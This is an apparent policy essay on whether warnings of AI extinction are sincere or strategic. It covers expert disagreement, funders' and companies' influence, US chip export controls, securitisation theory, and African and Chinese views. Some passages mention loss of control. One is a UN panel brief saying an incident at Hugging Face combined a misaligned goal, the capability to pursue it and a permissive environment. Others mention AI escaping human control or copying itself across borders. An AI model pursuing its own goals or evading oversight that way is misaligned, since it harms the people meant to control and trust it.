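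The writers report that expert opinion on extinction "varies greatly". Some experts find it plausible that loss of control could end in human extinction, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The writers trace the dispute to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will behave and where people will use it. They don't say how many experts are on each side, so a minister who reads the chapter will learn that the risk is disputed and possibly extreme, but not which view is typical.

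The contributors came from different camps. Kapoor was one of the writers, and the senior advisers included Narayanan, Hinton, the economist Daron Acemoglu, and Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to answer the AI Impacts questions. Because such a range of people were willing to advise on it, the report is better evidence of broad expert opinion than any open letter, although, according to its disclaimer, it does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor.

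Critics often say that the report is too technical and treats the dangers of AI mainly as properties of models, with too little on the companies and institutions that use them. The new edition is more open to this criticism than the 2025 edition because it narrows its scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier and drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. It leaves these subjects partly to a new United Nations panel, but keeps chapters on jobs and human autonomy. The social scientists among the advisers could comment on the drafts, but the report they were given was about frontier models.

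The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, whom the General Assembly appointed to serve in a personal capacity. Its first brief, on 21 September 2026, was about loss of control. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* found that the Hugging Face attack had combined a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The February report had listed the same three conditions for loss of control and found that AI systems were not yet capable enough for it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned against treating uncertainty about one as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

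Bengio co-chairs this panel as well. He also chaired a working group on the EU's Code of Practice, signed the 2023 and 2025 statements, and told the UN Security Council on 23 September that the world faced "an unprecedented threat" from uncontrolled AI (Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). Governments that think they have consulted several independent bodies have therefore heard repeatedly from the same very worried scientist. But the reports he chairs are milder than his speeches, which suggests that his co-authors and reviewers restrain him.

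### Philanthropists, companies and access

Critics suspect that funding influenced which experts governments heard. In October 2023, Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Horizon had received money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which also funded AI Impacts. Two months later, Politico reported that the research organisation RAND had helped draft Biden's executive order, including its requirement that developers report to the government. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. In Britain, Sunak chose the technology investor Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. Two months earlier, Hogarth had published an essay in the Financial Times arguing for slowing the race to "God-like AI".

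Open Philanthropy replied that Horizon was a separate organisation, and Horizon said it aimed to bring technical knowledge into government, not to promote a policy. RAND said it had supplied recommendations and technical expertise. These replies are reasonable, since Congressional offices are short of people who understand AI and few other funders were offering to pay for them. But a funder can have influence without giving orders. If it mainly supports people from circles that take existential risk seriously, ministers and legislators will meet more such people than they would by chance.

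Most of Biden's order dealt with familiar harms such as discrimination and job losses, which does not suggest that these advisers captured the government.

AI company chiefs have had easier access to governments than any fellow. Sunak met the heads of three AI companies days before they signed the extinction statement, and Burnham spoke to two of them before his appearance in Parliament. Kayser-Bril argues that such executives were following a strategy of drawing attention to enormous future dangers so that present harms look small and only their companies seem able to manage the technology. Tobacco companies, by contrast, fought regulation by insisting that the evidence of harm was too weak. He doubts that the AI executives agreed on their strategy in a secret meeting and thinks it more likely that they saw how well the story worked.

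In March 2023 Elon Musk and others called for a moratorium on training more powerful models. Kayser-Bril's best evidence is that none of the executives who signed observed it. But he is wrong to claim that official documents from as early as 2016 never mentioned such fears. A White House report of October 2016 described a scenario in which superintelligent machines left people "extinct at worst". It concluded that such long-term concerns should have little effect on current policy. American officials already knew of the idea, but politicians took it more seriously in 2023.

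The September warnings revived a simpler version of the charge. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that warnings of extinction advertise how powerful the product is. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. The timing looked suspicious because Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market flotation that could value it at $2 trillion. But Coxon had left two months before his shares would have vested, and said he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for controlling superintelligence was also unlikely to attract investors.

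AI companies' lobbying records are a better test than their motives. In 2023, while Altman was warning of extinction, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act, arguing that its general-purpose models should not count as high-risk. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Anthropic gave the bill cautious support after amendments, but the governor vetoed it. In 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped finance a political fund with more than $100 million to spend against strict state regulation.

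This record fits poorly with JD Vance's theory that AI companies talk about danger to get rules that hurt their rivals, because many of the companies fought the rules. It fits better with Kayser-Bril's theory that they want to avoid regulation. But companies using future catastrophes as a distraction should have welcomed a bill about such catastrophes, and three of the largest opposed it. They seem to have disliked binding rules whether or not the rules concerned future catastrophes. At least one company also acted on its concerns. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the Hugging Face breach led OpenAI to pause its own training, and Altman said companies might have to pace development so that society could catch up.

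### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Kayser-Bril's theory, like many other critics' complaints, depends on the claim that talk of AI doom distracts from existing harms. *Nature* made this argument in a 2023 editorial urging people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. Lennard (2026) repeated it in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in the week after Coxon's resignation, naming data centres and AI weapons as the neglected harms. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, raises a related worry that people will use AI to oppress and kill one another.

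Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether the distraction effect occurs in individuals. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions about one topic: existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. The fourth group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

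If extinction stories distract people, those who read them should have become less concerned about immediate harms than those who read nothing. The table gives the change in average rating. Results in bold remained statistically significant after correction for the large number of tests.

| Effect of reading about existential risk | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
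| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | **+0.28** | — | **+0.25** |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | **+0.18** | — | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | — | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | — | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one result suggests that reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, participants who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction. The effect did not recur in the third and largest experiment. The 95% confidence interval for that experiment, calculated from the published figures, is roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so any distracting effect is probably small. Every group in that experiment also considered immediate harms more likely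 than existential ones.

This is good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines does not make people stop caring about bias or job losses, but the experiments did not test the effect of months of such headlines. More importantly, participants could rate every risk highly, whereas a minister with one slot for a bill, or a fixed budget for AI research, has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

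To test whether attention to existential risk displaces governments' work on present harms, researchers would have to compare the parliamentary time, staff and money devoted to those harms before and after ministers took up existential risk, and separate its influence from that of other changes. The recorded cases are mixed. Britain's AI Security Institute dropped bias from its remit and kept its work on loss of control, which looks like displacement, but it also kept working on present harms such as fraud and child abuse. The EU delayed its rules on AI in hiring and credit for other reasons.

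## The argument that existential-risk talk serves geopolitical strategy

Some of the people who took concern about extinction to Washington also helped to design American policy towards China. Critics regard this overlap as a sign that talk of existential risk serves the strategies of Western states, but they don't all mean the same thing:

- The race argument is that officials who expected decisive AI to arrive soon used this belief to justify racing China and restricting its supply of chips.
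- The securitisation argument is that governments present AI as a threat to survival so that people will accept measures they would otherwise resist.
- The standing argument is that Britain took up existential risk to gain influence as the host of a new kind of summit.
- The exclusion argument is that Western states define "safety" in a way that leaves out other countries' concerns.

Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, Britain might have wanted prestige without caring about Chinese chips, and American officials might have competed with China without thinking about extinction.

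### Two meanings of "existential"

In the literature that follows Bostrom, an existential risk threatens humanity's future, but in debates about China, "existential" usually refers to the survival of a country or a political system. Transformer reports that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement just after Trump's second inauguration telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Wang and other executives had long argued that China was an existential threat to American democracy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival is at stake". Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, asks whether the United States and China are in a "World War II-like existential struggle" or something more like the Cold War.

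People who fear human extinction mostly want to slow or control AI development, while people who fear national defeat want to speed it up. Counting how often officials say "existential" would therefore combine two groups that usually give opposite advice.

Existential risk and geopolitical rivalry overlap in one case. A government that used AI to gain permanent control of the world could impose a dictatorship from which humanity never recovered, and Bostrom's definition of existential risk would cover that even if nobody died. Anyone who thinks the first country to build superintelligence will dominate forever can therefore treat losing the race to China as an existential risk by that definition.

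### How the race argument works

According to Transformer, three ideas became popular among American policymakers after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", or lasting dominance. If all three are true, a lead of a few months could decide who runs the world. Training advanced AI takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and American companies design the best ones, so restricting chips was an obvious way to slow China down.

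Talk of an AI race predates these beliefs. China announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. The same year, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI could keep up only with billions of dollars of public money. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a government advisory body chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI.

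The critics' best evidence is biographical. Transformer cites a WIRED report that traced the chip controls to a few people who had worked together at a Georgetown University research centre and in the White House. One was Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and then worked for Schmidt's commission. The others included Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who became technology advisers in Biden's White House. Dario Amodei also warns about the dangers of AI and has called for tighter chip controls. In 2024 he described an "entente strategy", in which allied democracies would develop AI quickly, keep key chips from their rivals, and offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits if they became liberal democracies.

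Fear of losing control of AI can become a justification for racing China. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) says people who work on AI often tell him that America must slow down before it builds something that escapes human control, but that it can't unless China does, and China won't. This argument depends on the claim that China won't slow down, and Thompson notes that many of the people who make it start by admitting they are not China experts.

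The biographies show that the same people held both views, but not that one view caused the other. Transformer says concern about AGI partly drove the controls, but by its account the three ideas spread among senior officials only after the first controls were in place. Many people who worry about existential risk also oppose the race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the research behind Transformer's article, calls the race to a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could come true because people believe it. Transformer deserves some credit for criticising its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which the article names among the organisations that seem to have shaped Biden's policy.

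It may also be wrong to assume that China is racing to build AGI. Transformer notes that China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and that its government has not gathered computing power in one place, as a serious state project to build AGI would require. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) argues that the idea of a race oversimplifies both countries' goals. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes the assumption that the winner takes everything. It estimates that the gap between the two countries' best models has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three, even though the United States had been tightening its chip controls. A defender of the controls could reply that the gap would have narrowed sooner without them.

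Under Trump, officials still describe AI as a race, but they no longer have to believe that AGI is imminent. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". For officials like him, winning means getting the rest of the world to use American chips and software. Companies have also cited the race to oppose laws on catastrophic risk. A website funded by Andreessen Horowitz told Californians in 2024 that Senate Bill 1047, which was meant to prevent AI catastrophes, would "let China take the lead on AI".

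### The chip controls and their official reasons

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, decides which technologies need an export licence. Its rules on AI chips have changed direction several times.

| Date | Main change | Effect on China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment sent to China, with most applications presumed refused | Tighter |
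| November 2023 | Licences for sales to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent, wherever they operate | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Worldwide licensing of advanced chips, and controls on closed AI models | Tighter, partly through third countries |
| May 2025 | No enforcement of certain new requirements in the January rule | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of some chip sales to China | Looser |
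| November 2026 | Licences for chips in foreign data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies | Tighter |

Officials explained the first rule at length in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). They wrote that China was using advanced computing to modernise its armed forces, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor its citizens. They described AI as a tool for faster military decisions and better surveillance, and did not suggest that it might escape human control or that the first country to build AGI would dominate the others. Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022) calls the policy "technology containment" and says Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had previewed it in a speech that September.

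The January 2025 rule came closest to the concerns of AI safety researchers. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, it aimed to keep advanced AI out of the hands of malicious actors. That concern is about how people might use AI, not about AI acting by itself. The rule also introduced controls on the weights of closed models. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone would need them to copy the model. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) calls these controls new, so Transformer is mistaken in saying that the October 2022 controls covered weights.

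Trump's officials loosened this system before tightening it again. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* notes that the 2023 licence requirement stayed in force even after the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped enforcing parts of the 2025 rule. The Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) dropped the presumption that officials would refuse certain sales to China.

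The November 2026 rule restricts remote access to advanced chips. A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could rent time on them in countries such as Malaysia. Data centres that sell Chinese companies significant amounts of this time now need a licence for the chips. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with exceptions for qualifying American companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

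The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) refers to "super intelligence (SI) chips", the term Trump had told agencies to use. The rule's stated purpose is to stop customers getting round existing restrictions, and officials did not mention loss of control.

The official reasons may be incomplete. The Bureau wrote these rules to protect national security and foreign policy interests, so an official who privately feared Chinese AGI would probably have written about missiles anyway. The texts can't prove Transformer wrong, but a critic who thinks beliefs about AGI drove the controls has to rely on journalism and biographies rather than the government's stated reasons.

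The timing is stronger evidence against the claim that extinction talk was the justification for the controls. They began almost two months before ChatGPT's release and more than a year before the Bletchley summit. A Fudan University account starts earlier, with the first Trump administration's restrictions on Huawei and other Chinese companies, which came before large AI models existed.

### Securitisation, step by step

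Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitisation in a 1998 book. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, apply it to 25 American texts by government bodies, technical experts and the press. The process has four steps:

1. Someone with authority, the "securitising actor", says that something valuable is in danger. The theory calls the thing in danger the "referent object". It is usually the state.
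2. The actor presents the danger as urgent and as a threat to the object's survival.
3. An audience accepts or rejects this claim.
4. If the audience accepts it, the actor can take extraordinary measures, such as secrecy or coercion, that normal politics would not allow.

Biden's October 2023 order is a good test of this argument because critics cite it and the dangers it covers include evasion of human control. The October 2022 chip rule is a useful comparison.

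| Element | Biden's AI order | Chip rule |
|---|---|---|
| Securitising actor | The president | Commerce Department officials |
| Referent object | National security, but also workers, consumers and civil rights | National security |
| Threat | Many risks, with no single enemy | China's armed forces, including their nuclear weapons |
| Audience | Agencies, companies, Congress and the public | Companies, Congress and allied governments |
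| Extraordinary measures | A Korean War law compels companies to report on their models | Officials refuse most licences, and the rule took effect before the public could comment |

The chip rule fits the theory better. Officials named an enemy and cited the "urgent need for this rule to counter China's actions" as the reason for skipping the usual consultation on chipmaking equipment. Skipping it was only mildly extraordinary, because export rules often take effect before anyone outside government can comment.

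Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells reached a similar view of Biden's order by labelling passages in each text with 30 codes and counting the labels. In the order, 42% of the labels were "risk", 20% "regulation" and 1.6% "militarization". In a report by the National Security Commission on AI, "militarization" made up 10.7% and "regulation" only 3.3%, and the commission mentioned China 696 times. The researchers call the order "risk-based" securitisation, meaning that Biden treated AI as a security matter but proposed precautions rather than emergency measures. They also note that the duty to report test results resembles normal practice in aviation and medicine. Such counts show a text's emphasis rather than its effects, but here the emphasis is consistent with the measures proposed.

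In Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's study, the text that most clearly presents AI as a threat to survival is the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, which treats humanity as the thing under threat and compares AI to nuclear war. They call this "macrosecuritisation", which means presenting something as a threat above the level of any one state. Scientists and executives made that claim. Some campaigners have since asked for a ban on superintelligence, an extraordinary measure that might follow from it, but no Western government has agreed to one.

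This is a problem for the critics, because the theory gives them reason to expect extinction talk and rivalry between states to work against each other. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite the political scientist Nathan Sears, who found that attempts to rally states around threats to humanity have mostly failed because great powers put their own security first. A government gives its rivals a reason to cooperate when it stresses the danger to all humans, but discourages them from cooperating when it stresses the danger from China.

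Geopolitical strategy and AI safety can still support each other. If a government made AI companies guard their models against Chinese spies, this would also keep the models from terrorists. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compare this to the United States' decision to end its biological weapons programme, which it made partly for its own security and which made everyone safer.

### Britain's gain and America's loss

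Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours rapid adoption of AI, makes the argument about national standing in *Jumping on the Bletchley Declaration’s Existential AI Risk Bandwagon Hurts the US*. He calls the Bletchley summit a "strategic opportunity" for a country with good researchers but a medium-sized economy. Britain could not match the markets, capital or workforces of the United States, China and the EU, but as host it could choose the subject and the guests, who included the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety. No other government had yet taken the lead on preventing an AI catastrophe.

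Britain's later record fits this explanation. It built an institute whose expertise other countries want, it has passed no law that would impose costs on AI developers, and its prime minister now hopes to name an international compact after Manchester. But a country of Britain's size that sincerely feared losing control of AI would probably have done much the same, since it could not manage the danger alone. The best evidence against a pure prestige motive is that Britain acknowledged the risk in its 2021 strategy, before it had a summit to host, and kept funding the Institute after later summits had stopped focusing on safety.

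Contrary to the critics, Castro mainly argues that existential-risk talk damages the United States. He says that if officials warn that AI might destroy humanity, legislators will not want to fund its development and the public will not want to use it. The United States had the most to lose because it had the leading AI companies, while most other signatories had none that future rules would affect. He wanted American diplomats to use the summit to win support for their own technical standards.

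Castro overstates what happened at Bletchley, where the signatories avoided the words "existential" and "extinction". His prediction also looks wrong so far. By 2026 American companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, according to an analyst quoted by Transformer, and the US government was pursuing "global dominance" in AI. Perhaps the talk of extinction stopped too soon to have the effect he feared.

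His reasoning is still a problem for the critics. Talk of extinction invites restrictions on the most advanced developers, which are mostly American, so it is an odd strategy for a government that wants to stay ahead. A critic could answer that a strategy can cost a country's own companies money and still hurt its rival more, as chip controls do by reducing Nvidia's sales and China's access to chips. But officials justified those controls by pointing to China's military, so they didn't need to frighten anyone about American AI.

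### Whose concerns count as safety

The exclusion argument does not depend on anyone intending to exclude other countries. If "safety" means preventing disasters caused by the most advanced models, the countries that build those models will dominate the discussion, and harms that matter more elsewhere will be treated as a separate subject, such as ethics or development. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* raises this concern. It lists harms already present in Africa, including doctored audio that inflamed ethnic tensions in Kenya's 2022 election and police use of facial recognition in Uganda. It warns that governments focused on the technical side of safety may overlook AI's social and economic effects.

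Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, examined what African governments themselves say. They collected 35 speeches, press releases and public statements made between 2023 and 2026 by ten countries and the African Union, as well as the national AI strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries and the Union. They judged the collection too small and varied for automated analysis, so they read every document in full. They rated each strategy on its tone, its emphasis on development, its attention to safety, and how detailed its plans for implementation were.

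Every country's strategy scored high on development. On safety, two (Nigeria's and Morocco's) scored high, four medium to high, one medium and six low. In their public statements, four governments acted as "development champions" and said little about risk, three stressed governance, and three tried to balance the two. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, expressed the champions' view when he said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI".

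When African governments did discuss risk, they mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybercrime and lost jobs, which Iluobe and Selvan call "proximate" risks. Iluobe and Selvan found almost nothing on "structural" risks, such as the concentration of power, weaker human oversight, or advanced systems that pursue goals of their own. This supports part of the exclusion argument, because these governments' priorities differ from the agenda set at Bletchley. They also report that only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes.

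But Iluobe and Selvan want African governments to pay more attention to structural risks and to join the forums that discuss them. They don't conclude that the West should drop its concerns. They thank people they met at an effective altruism conference for inspiring further thoughts, so they may be more worried about long-term risks than most African researchers. Their ratings are also their own judgements, and they studied how African governments present AI, not how Western governments responded. They suggest that technology companies encourage governments to favour adoption. If so, foreign influence may be making African governments too enthusiastic about AI rather than too frightened of it.

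A Chinese scholar makes a broader version of the argument in Inquirer's *AI’s greatest risk* (2025). The author, an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, had long wondered why a threat to everyone's survival did not unite governments. The answer, the scholar suggests, is that nobody can prove which AI risk is greatest, so each power promotes the definition that suits it:

- The United States stresses existential risk from frontier models, which makes Silicon Valley both the source of the danger and an essential partner in controlling it.
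- Europe stresses ethics and trustworthy AI, where it can use its experience of regulation.
- China calls AI safety "a global public good", which challenges Western leadership.

The scholar applies the same suspicion to China as to the West, which few critics do, and proposes accepting that countries see risk differently and letting them test different rules as "competitive governance laboratories".

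The description of the United States was out of date when the essay appeared in September 2025, eight months after Trump returned to office. The remedy also suits some risks better than others. Countries can try different rules on hiring software and compare the results, since a mistake in one country mostly harms people there. But a system that escaped human control could copy itself across borders and harm even countries with good rules.

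### Chinese readings of the American debate

Zhou Zhou, who writes a newsletter on Chinese technology, was similarly suspicious of the American alarm of September 2026. *U.S. "AI Doomsday"* (Zhou, 2026) argues that Americans were really fighting over who gets to define danger. Amodei had asked for outside evaluators in AI laboratories, coordination among developers and limited exemptions from competition law. Within a week, Anthropic announced that it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models, with each company expecting to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Zhou thinks Amodei's plan could preserve the companies' commercial advantages and America's technological lead, while the public had no say.

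Zhou is equally critical of the other side. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia had recently reported $96.2 billion in quarterly revenue, suggested that fear of AI cyberattacks was creating demand for new products. Zhou replies that Huang had an enormous interest of his own in AI's expansion. The essay makes a stronger case against the companies than against Western governments, since Trump was calling the danger a hoax at the time.

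The Chinese government has itself argued that existential-risk talk serves geopolitical strategy. On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the American discussion "fear-mongering" that would only hamper sound global governance of AI. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that people in China also saw the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to preserve America's lead, and Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, attributes the same view to Beijing. The suspicion was natural after four years of chip controls, whatever the researchers who issued the warnings had intended.

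Some Chinese engineers distrust AI companies more than the technology. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Liu fears that a few companies will keep the best AI for a tiny minority, and especially does not want Anthropic to control it. Liu would rather not race at all, but feels forced to because other companies will probably build the same systems anyway, which is the same reasoning Thompson heard from Americans.

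Beijing, however, also treats loss of control as a risk. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, and The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers described. Chinese scientists also meet Western colleagues through the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells quote a 2024 statement from the dialogues warning of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes".

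The clearest official example came in November 2026, when *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an intelligence explosion and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, considered this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some readers may take the warning as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy, and the journal did not ask anyone to slow down. Even so, it described existential risk more plainly than most Western governments have since 2023.

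China's priorities still differ from those of the worried American researchers. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column, argues that Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart. China's warnings could also be as strategic as anyone else's, because a government cut off from the best chips gains from rules that apply to everybody and from an international body in which it has a vote.

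Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026). At their November meeting in Shenzhen, Xi said AI should remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Yet the next day Trump said the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", though the only detail reported was that people should stay involved in military decisions. China has thus been at least as willing as the United States to talk about human control, which would be surprising if the subject mainly served Western strategy against China.

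### What each version predicts

An argument about hidden motives is hard to test directly, but each version implies that some events are more likely than others.

| Version | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Chip controls tighten when officials expect decisive AI and loosen when they don't | A partial fit. They loosened under advisers who doubted that AGI was near, but began before ChatGPT and tightened again in November 2026 |
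| Securitisation | Governments talk of extinction, then take exceptional measures | A poor fit. Officials mostly justified their strongest measures by pointing to China or cyberattacks |
| Standing | Britain prefers summits and expertise to costly laws | A good fit, but sincere concern predicts the same |
| Exclusion | The agenda changes when other countries host, and non-Western governments don't share the concern | Half right. India changed the agenda, but China, Kenya and others have endorsed human control of AI |

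The year 2025 was a rough test of whether the AI race depends on talk of extinction. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models, It’s About Compute* called 2025 "kind of a dead year for safety", and concern about extinction had almost disappeared from American official statements. If the race had depended on that concern, it should have weakened, yet the government declared itself in a race for global dominance. In September 2026 Trump rejected the warnings outright, and two months later his officials tightened the chip controls.

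The United States already had military and economic reasons to contain China, so it did not need existential-risk talk to compete. Such talk may still have contributed under Biden, when some influential advisers both worried about existential risk and favored competing with China. The most defensible version of the critique is that beliefs about powerful and imminent AI, which are common among people who worry about extinction, probably strengthened the containment policy. This is a narrower claim than that Western governments adopted the fear of extinction as a strategy.

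### Usefulness, motive and truth

Even if existential-risk talk fit a government's strategy perfectly, that would not settle whether the government sincerely believes in the risk or whether the risk is real. A government can benefit from a belief it holds for other reasons, and it can promote a true belief for selfish ones. In the early 1960s the United States paid for a worldwide network of seismographs to detect Soviet nuclear tests, and the network's measurements also helped geologists confirm that the continents move.

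A critic who infers motive from usefulness would need evidence that officials chose the existential framing for its benefits, or would have dropped it without them. Minutes, drafts or testimony could provide this. Matheny and his colleagues may simply have believed that AI was dangerous and that China would handle it worse. Their careers show that they had the opportunity to use one belief to serve the other, but not that they did so cynically.

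Motive does affect how much a government's warning is worth as evidence. Suppose somebody gives a danger a 5% chance of being real, and a government with nothing to gain would issue a warning 80% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it were not. After hearing the warning, the person should raise the estimate to about 17%:

(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 0.17

If the government would gain so much from the warning that it would issue it 80% of the time whether or not the risk is real, the estimate should stay at 5%. A selfish motive can make the warning worthless as evidence, but it can't justify lowering the estimate. The risk depends on what AI systems can do and how well people can control them, so a critic who wants to show that it is small has to argue about those questions.

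The same reasoning applies to people who deny the risk. A government that wants to win an AI race has an obvious interest in calling the danger a hoax, so Trump's denial is weak evidence that AI is safe, though his motive doesn't make the danger any more likely to be real.
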